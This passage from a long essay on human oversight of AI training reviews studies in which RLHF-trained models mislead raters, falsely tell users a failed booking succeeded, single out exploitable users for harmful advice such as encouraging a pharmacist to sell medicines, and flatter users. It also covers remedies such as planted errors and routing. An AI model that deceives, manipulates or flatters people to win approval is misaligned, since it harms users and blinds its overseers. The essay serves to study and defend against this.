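Later work cast doubt on how much the reading results show about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable for the model. The reward models did not see the passages. The trained model could do little better than guess, so it could improve almost nothing except the persuasiveness of its arguments. In the paper's reruns, it gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

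Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena setup with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could reason before answering. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

The critics then shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They would have taken such a fall as a sign that the model was exploiting the reward. This is weaker evidence against the original finding than it may seem, because a model can become more convincing while its accuracy stays flat. Settling the question would require human judgments, and the critics did not repeat the human study.

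Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that training software commonly shortens texts, and that hiding the passage imitated people who have no time to check a long source. The second argument is somewhat persuasive for user feedback. For example, a tenant who asks about notice periods has not read the law, so he can judge only whether the answer sounds right. But the argument does not explain why the model should lack the passage too, since a current chatbot often knows the answer.

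The reading experiment is therefore best understood as a test of questions that neither the model nor the rater can answer. Training on approval may do much less harm where the model can find the right answer and the reward can distinguish it from wrong ones. The criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics did not rerun that experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

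The critics do not dismiss the wider danger. One of them, Micah Carroll, also co-led the 2024 experiment with simulated users, which studied feedback from users instead of paid raters.

### Learning which users to exploit

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these examples, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

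The model learned different harmful behaviours in different settings. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, because no user could see the error and users disliked hearing about it. In therapy-like conversations, some simulated users wanted permission to do something harmful and rewarded the model for giving it. One trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling the pharmacy's medicines was a clever plan.

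In the first experiments, every user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing exploitable users with users who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the others normally.

The model could tell exploitable users from the others because each conversation began with a user profile, like the notes an assistant with a memory might keep. The researchers had asked for profiles implying that the exploitable users were "gullible" or "overdependent on the chatbot therapist". The other profiles described people who made their own decisions.

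The model could learn to target exploitable users without being told they were gullible. In a follow-up, exploitable users were described as liking red and the others as liking blue, and the model learned to exploit the red-lovers faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another version without profiles, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

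### Why a small group can matter

If a model had to treat everyone alike, 2% of users would have little influence. But a model chooses its reply after reading the conversation, and the training can push it in different directions for different people. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, and let $x$ be everything the model sees, including the user's profile. In standard RLHF with a strong penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, the chance of a harmful reply changes by roughly

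$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, r \mid x),$$

where $r$ is the reward and the covariance is taken over the replies that the starting model might give to $x$. If harmful replies earn more approval from people with a certain profile, training makes them more likely for that profile, whatever everyone else prefers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes formal work by Shapira and colleagues, who found that a covariance of this kind determines whether training makes a model more sycophantic.

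Suppose, with invented numbers, that exploitable users approve of 90% of harmful replies and 40% of careful ones, while other users approve of 10% of harmful replies and 80% of careful ones. If 2% of users are exploitable, a model that must treat everyone alike earns 79.2% approval with careful replies and 11.6% with harmful ones. A model that recognises the exploitable users and gives harmful replies only to them earns 80.2%. The developer would see approval rise by one percentage point and might take it for a small improvement.

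However, the model needs a good clue about which users are exploitable. With these numbers, a harmful reply raises the expected reward only if the user is exploitable with a probability above 58%. If half of all users are exploitable, a clue 1.4 times as common among them as among other users is enough. If only 2% are, the clue must be about 69 times as common. The experiments with favourite colours and identical opening messages used an even mix of users, so they do not show that a model could identify a 2% minority without a revealing profile.

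The way the researchers chose their training examples could also have magnified the minority's influence. They describe taking the top sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations. If exploitable users gave the highest ratings and the selection pooled all users, a group of 2% could supply almost a third of the thumbs up. Ratings from real users can also give a minority too much influence if people with strong feelings rate more often.

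Ordinary tests can easily miss this behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and often found no increase even in models trained entirely on exploitable users. When 2% of the users in training were exploitable, the differences from the original model disappeared. A benchmark of quiz questions contains none of the user profiles that trigger the harmful behaviour. Testing on a random sample of real users would be better, but if 2% of users are exploitable, a sample of 100 would contain two of them on average and none about 13% of the time.

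Paid raters are harder to single out. They usually judge conversations that contain no information about them, so a model can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. This protection disappears if raters write the prompts themselves, because the conversation can then reveal something about the person who will judge it.

### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on the public benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the problem was getting better.

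Filtering the training conversations worked better. Before training, another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed replies it judged harmful, even if the user had liked them. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the removed replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every case.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline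 cases that remained.

The same kind of judge could detect obvious harm after training if it saw conversations like those in the training data. Outsiders usually do not have access to such conversations, so they would struggle to run this check. Asking the model to reason in writing before it replied did not help much either. The model almost always justified the harmful advice, usually as being good for the user.

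### Older models and invented users

Both experiments used small models that are now old, so their results may not hold for newer ones. Williams and colleagues saw the same harmful behaviours when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also far weaker than current assistants. A stronger model might be better at recognising exploitable users, or its safety training might be harder to undo.

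Newer models do adapt to user profiles, but to very different degrees. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages that invited them to agree with a user when they should have objected or added a qualification. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user made inappropriate agreement more common in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of someone else had little effect.

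This experiment did not train the models on user feedback, so it cannot show that feedback caused the behaviour. Without profiles, the models gave the most undeserved agreement to users who signalled that they did not want to be contradicted, agreeing inappropriately with 34.2% of their messages, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to disagreement. The first group was not obviously gullible, which suggests that a model can give in to stubborn users as well as exploit trusting ones.

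The simulated users are a more serious weakness. Williams and colleagues instructed the exploitable ones to reward harmful advice, so the experiment shows what a model does if such people exist but doesn't measure how common they are. These users also differ from the deferential people in earlier experiments. Their profiles described them as gullible, but the model learned from their preference for being told what they wanted to hear. Someone who trusts whatever a chatbot recommends might instead give a thumbs-up to careful and harmful advice alike, in which case training wouldn't favor harmful advice.

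The simulated feedback was also the model's only reward in the main experiments, whereas developers usually combine several reward signals. Combining them can limit the damage, though it did not prevent the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's test of training on heart emojis, addresses some of these objections. It used a larger model (Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters), reactions from real users and two other rewards, for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3. Meta trained three versions, in which the hearts had weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. It assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

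| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tended to give hearts at the end of friendly conversations, so the models learned to say goodbye. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still writing. It also became more cheerful. Both versions trained on hearts ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question. The version with the lower weight avoided the repeated goodbyes, which suggests that other rewards can limit side effects if user feedback has little weight.

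In this real-world case, a model learned to earn approval in ways that did not help the user, but the effects were much milder than in the simulations. The test did not measure whether users approved more wrong answers. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, so it would have done little to discourage convincing mistakes.

A small group of users could have strongly influenced this training, since only about one message in a thousand received a heart. Hearts were common in conversations about bonding with the AI, and they increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The reward model's input also included up to ten earlier turns of each conversation, which may contain clues about the user. The results are broken down by type of conversation, not by user, so they cannot show whether the model treated some people differently.

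Another Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel*, found that reward models do use such clues. The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict thumbs partly by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply. The model also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, so the predictions favoured flattery too.

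Another experiment, reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), examined misleading language directly. RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). This supports the finding that satisfaction can rise during training while honesty falls, but it does not show whether some raters were easier to mislead than others.

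### Whose preferences enter the data

Differences between raters would matter most if some groups reliably preferred answers that others rejected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three public datasets of human choices for a preference for answers that agree with the user. They used a language model to identify which answer in each pair agreed more. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose that answer than the other one.

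| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Website users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

People only weakly preferred answers that agreed with the user, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when a user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters clearly favoured answers that agreed with it, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured answers that did not. A reward model trained on the Chatbot Arena data could therefore learn to favour agreement with invalid moral claims, which one trained on the Community Alignment data would not.

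The comparison does not prove that the voters themselves were more easily flattered, because the three groups judged different conversations, answered different questions about them and chose between answers from different models. To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers would have to show each group the same answers and train a separate copy of the model on each group's choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the choices but did not train a model on them.

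Temporary differences between raters could matter as well as lasting ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* presents the hypothesis that working conditions shift raters' judgement and a plan for testing it, but no results.

Better raters would not solve every problem with preference data, because even a rater who always picks the better answer will strengthen a bias that tends to appear in the better answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by quality and had no preference for the word itself, and human judges showed a similar pattern of choices. RLHF nevertheless raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%, because the choices recorded which answer was better but not why. The researchers had deliberately created the link between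 quality and the word, and the bias did not grow when they removed it.

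## Tests of ways to make oversight withstand deference

In the film experiments, many people gave up right answers once an AI offered them wrong ones. One remedy is to collect people's judgements before they see the AI's. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind, the "hybrid confirmation tree", on their ten datasets. A person and an AI answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

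The researchers reused answers that people had already given without AI, tried every possible pair of people on each case, and compared the results with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

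The tree also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who saw an explanation along with the AI's advice. It did worse in three, all involving spotting fake hotel reviews. The tiebreaker was little better than chance on that task, since people working alone judged only 51.1% of the reviews correctly.

The results depended heavily on how accurate the tiebreaker was. In the five datasets that allowed a comparison, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when their tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, but about 1 point worse when the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third. An organisation with few experts would therefore do well to reserve them for settling disagreements.

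However, the tree is worse than people with advice at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the tree was right 11.9 percentage points less often than they were, but when the AI was right, it was right 10.4 points more often. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The tree rejects a wrong AI answer only if both people get the question right. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, it rejects 49% of the AI's errors (0.7 × 0.7). One person with the same accuracy who answers first, then sees the advice and switches to the AI's answer in a fifth of disagreements, rejects 56% (0.7 × 0.8).

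An overseer who mainly wants to find errors could keep the independent first answer, drop the vote, and investigate every disagreement. In this example, that would flag 70% of the AI's errors, but also 30% of its right answers. If the AI got 900 of 1,000 questions right, someone would have to check 340 answers to find 70 errors.

Both versions need people who can attempt the question themselves. It is reasonable to expect that of doctors and paid raters, but the tenant asked the chatbot about notice periods because he had no answer of his own.

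### Sending people only some of the cases

On many tasks, AI is now more accurate than the people available to check it, so asking them about every case can lower accuracy. With confidence-based routing, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

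The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The AI made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people judged. It made the other 125 with higher confidence, so routing would not have sent them to a person.

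Routing also depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts whether its answers are right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on a wider range of questions, including some about spotting deception. The AI (GPT-5-mini) was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of lay people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone that was too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

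Some of the same researchers then looked for tasks where people had more to add. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. People were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions. A perfect router, which would choose the right answer whenever either the people or the model had it, would therefore have raised accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of human help. Even with the best rule for each combination, routing scored 0.3 points lower on average than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

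### Help that makes people agree with the AI

The Google DeepMind researchers tested nine ways for their AI fact-checker to help people check sentences it was unsure about. People who saw its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence did worse than people without help on the sentences it had got wrong. Only one form of help improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. It showed people the AI's search results and quotations from sources, but not its reasoning or verdict. Combined with routing and majority voting, this raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

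The benefit did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, practice had raised the raters' unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made the raters less accurate. A developer that uses such help would have to keep testing whether it still works.

Xu and colleagues instead showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the AI was least confident. This raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%, a difference of less than one question in the test set of 122. About two thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI had got right. The gain on questions it had got wrong was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

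Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three candidate answers in random order. They also tested "subtask delegation", in which the AI splits a question into parts, answers the ones it is confident about and leaves the rest to the person. The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Kind of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
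|---|---|---|
| Evidence only (*Human-AI Complementarity*) | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Subtask delegation (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

In the study by Shi and colleagues, people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors with either kind of help, candidate answers or subtasks. Without help, they correctly answered 36.7% of the questions Sonnet had got wrong, but with three candidate answers they managed only 20.6%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the drop in corrected errors. People also became worse at recognising unsafe plans, identifying 89.7% of the detailed ones without help, but 81.2% with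 candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But a group that was only less skilled should have done worse whether the AI was right or wrong, and this group did better when the AI was right. The results may differ from the earlier study's because of the choice of questions. Xu and colleagues offered help only on questions where the AI was unsure. People rarely got those questions right by themselves, so they had few right answers to give up.

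### Beating simple deference

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that any such method should have to beat the simple alternative of believing whatever the model says.

In one experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first said how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

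Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so someone who believed it every time would have done about as well as either group without spending 20 minutes researching each question.

Online research often made matters worse, because participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. That inference is weak when a search is unlikely to turn up a contradiction. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested points were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

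Comparing accuracy alone can be unfair to human judges, though. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right. A judge who approves every answer is right 75% of the time but catches no errors, and developers could not use the approvals to tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge who rejects 5 of the 25 wrong answers and 6 of the 75 right ones is right only 74% of the time. But this judge approves 92% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so the verdicts would still favour right answers in training. Tests of a method should therefore check whether it catches errors as well as whether it is accurate.

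Beating the model's accuracy isn't proof of good oversight either. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues suspect that on factual questions, many participants answered when they knew the answer and believed the model when they didn't. A person who knows the answers to 20% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest would score 60% alone. Using this strategy with a model that is right 75% of the time, they would score 80%. But they would catch the model's errors only on questions whose answers they already knew, so they would catch none once the model could correctly answer every question they could.

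The transcripts of these conversations partly support this suspicion. Participants who reached the right answer exchanged fewer messages with the model on average than those who got it wrong (4.5 versus 5.6), so questioning the model at length did not seem to help. But hard questions could have caused both the longer conversations and the wrong answers.

Showing people arguments for both sides may be more promising. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in which some participants read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. It could still be worthwhile when the goal is to find the model's errors.

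### Planting known errors

A developer can measure how well raters catch errors by mixing known wrong answers in with ordinary ones. The share of the known wrong answers that a rater approves is an estimate of their false approval rate. The test also needs answers known to be right, because otherwise a rater who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Measuring one person this way takes many planted errors. If a rater approves 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. With 100 planted errors and the same approval rate, the interval would still be about 50% to 70%. Estimating the rate for whole groups, such as heavy and light users, is much easier.

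These estimates can improve a developer's conclusions without excluding anyone. Let $H$ be the share of right answers that a group approves, $F$ the share of wrong answers it approves and $A$ its overall approval rate. The share of answers that are really right is then

$$q = \frac{A-F}{H-F}.$$

If a group approves 95% of right answers ($H$) and 72% of wrong ones ($F$), an overall approval rate of 90% means about 78% of the answers are right. If $H$ and $F$ are nearly equal, the group can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and its approval rate contains almost no information about accuracy.

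The correction fails if the model's errors become more convincing than the planted ones. Suppose that after further training, users approve 85% of the model's wrong answers and its overall approval rate rises to 92%. A developer still using the old figure of 72% would calculate that accuracy had risen to 87%, when it had fallen to 70%. Wen and colleagues found that training can raise false approval by this much, so planted errors should come from the current model.

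Realistic errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. AI models caught the first set at once because the errors were too basic. Making harder ones required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes, such as removing the sentence that explained how the main outcome was calculated. Such deletions would test human raters for errors of omission.

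Another limit is that developers can plant only errors they know about. If a model makes a kind of mistake that nobody at the company has noticed, raters could pass every test and still approve outputs that contain it.

AI companies already use similar tests on AI systems that monitor other AI systems, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). For instance, Apollo Research planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see which ones an automatic reviewer missed. *Handoff* found that no company had run, or at least published, a comparable test of its human reviewers. It proposes planting flaws, such as a security hole hidden in code, and measuring how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

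Planted errors would also let developers pay raters for accuracy and tell them which ones they missed. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, that combination roughly doubled how often people rejected wrong advice. Planting wrong answers in ordinary users' conversations would be much harder to justify, because someone might act on one before learning it was false. Developers would need users to volunteer for this, and those who did might not be typical.

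### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Sometimes nobody knows which answers are right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rate anyway. They were thinking of medical records, where several people may record the same fact about a patient differently. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos of people's faces, sets out the steps:

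1. Use everyone's votes to guess the right label for each item.
2. Treat those guesses as true and calculate how often each rater is wrong.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Weighting annotators' labels by their estimated reliability can work well. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were usually wrong. With three labels per item, a majority vote was right 81.2% of the time, and the Dawid-Skene method, which uses such weights, was right 88.2% of the time. When mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to about 3 percentage points. However, deferential users may well share a blind spot, which simulated annotators do not unless someone programs them to.

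Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge the same 100 answers from a chatbot. Ana and Ben believe anything that sounds authoritative, while Cleo checks the answers.

| Answers | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| 10 obviously wrong | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 30 wrong but convincing | Approves | Approves | Rejects |

In the first step, the majority labels 90 answers right and 10 wrong. By those labels, Ana and Ben made no mistakes and Cleo made 30. The method therefore gives Ana and Ben more weight, which leaves the labels unchanged, so the method stops. But Cleo was right every time, and Ana and Ben approved 30 wrong answers.

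The method goes wrong because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. This is reasonable if raters make mistakes independently, since two people who often err at random will rarely agree. But the inference "breaks down completely" when mistakes are strongly linked, according to *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015). The paper gives a way to find groups of raters who agree with one another more than their agreement with everyone else would predict. This could help if only some raters share a blind spot, but it needs more than three raters.

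Adding raters does not help much if they all think alike. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent raters a panel is worth. If $k$ raters have biases that correlate at $\rho$, they reduce bias as well as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent raters would. Twelve raters with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1. Their average verdict looks much more stable than one person's, but is nearly as biased.

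If everyone shares the blind spot, analyzing their verdicts alone cannot reveal it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches this conclusion about panels of AI judges, where detecting a shared error requires an outside reference or further assumptions. Planted errors can provide that reference. If the developer had planted 10 of the 30 convincing errors, it would have seen Ana and Ben approve all 10 and Cleo reject them.

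Checking for contradictions is easier but weaker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave AI models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both has made a mistake, and a researcher can count such mistakes without knowing which claim is true. The same method might work for people. A rater could see a confident answer that the notice period is thirty days and, some time later, an equally confident answer that it is sixty. Someone who approved both would be deferring. But someone who consistently believed the wrong answer would pass, so the check gives only a minimum number of errors.

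### When deferential users are the authority

A developer that knows which users approve the most errors could give their ratings less weight. The main objection is that ratings measure more than accuracy. Users who believe every answer about notice periods still know whether a reply was too long, too cold or useless for their purpose. *Human-AI Complementarity* similarly argues that people in general are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences.

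Down-weighting deferential users can therefore discount their views on questions where they are the authority, such as what they prefer. Suppose half of all users are deferential and 70% of them prefer short answers, while only 40% of the other half do. Overall, 55% prefer short answers. If the developer gives deferential users a third as much weight as the others because they miss factual errors, the weighted share falls to 47.5%, and the assistant learns to write long answers that most of its users don't want.

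Other differences between the groups would carry over in the same way. Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. If these people also defer more, excluding them would tune the assistant to the preferences of people who know more about AI and are less willing to use it. Filtering raters can also change judgements about values, as happened when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators.

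Developers could avoid much of this by asking separately whether an answer suited the rater and whether it was accurate. Everyone could answer the first question, and their ratings would count equally. Only raters who had done well at catching planted errors in the relevant subject, or who had time and sources to check, would judge accuracy. Training could then reward an answer for pleasing users only if it had passed the accuracy check. An AI judge could do some of the checking, though in the simulated-user experiments AI filters missed subtler forms of manipulation.

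Reliability would need a separate score for each subject. The plumber in the earlier example missed most errors about tax but caught most errors about plumbing. With a single score, her judgment would count for too little on plumbing or too much on tax.

The separation can never be complete. The tenant likes the answer about thirty days partly because he believes it, and might like it much less if he knew it was false. A developer could show people the result of the accuracy check before asking what they think of an answer, but a wrong result would mislead them too. Many questions about relationships or careers have no factual answer to check, and for those, asking people again some weeks later might be more informative than asking a stricter rater.

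### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

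For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These separate checks resemble the independent judgements in the confirmation tree, but both people must agree with the system, and the law does not require them to judge before seeing its result.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation could train its staff about automation bias without testing them on planted errors. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.
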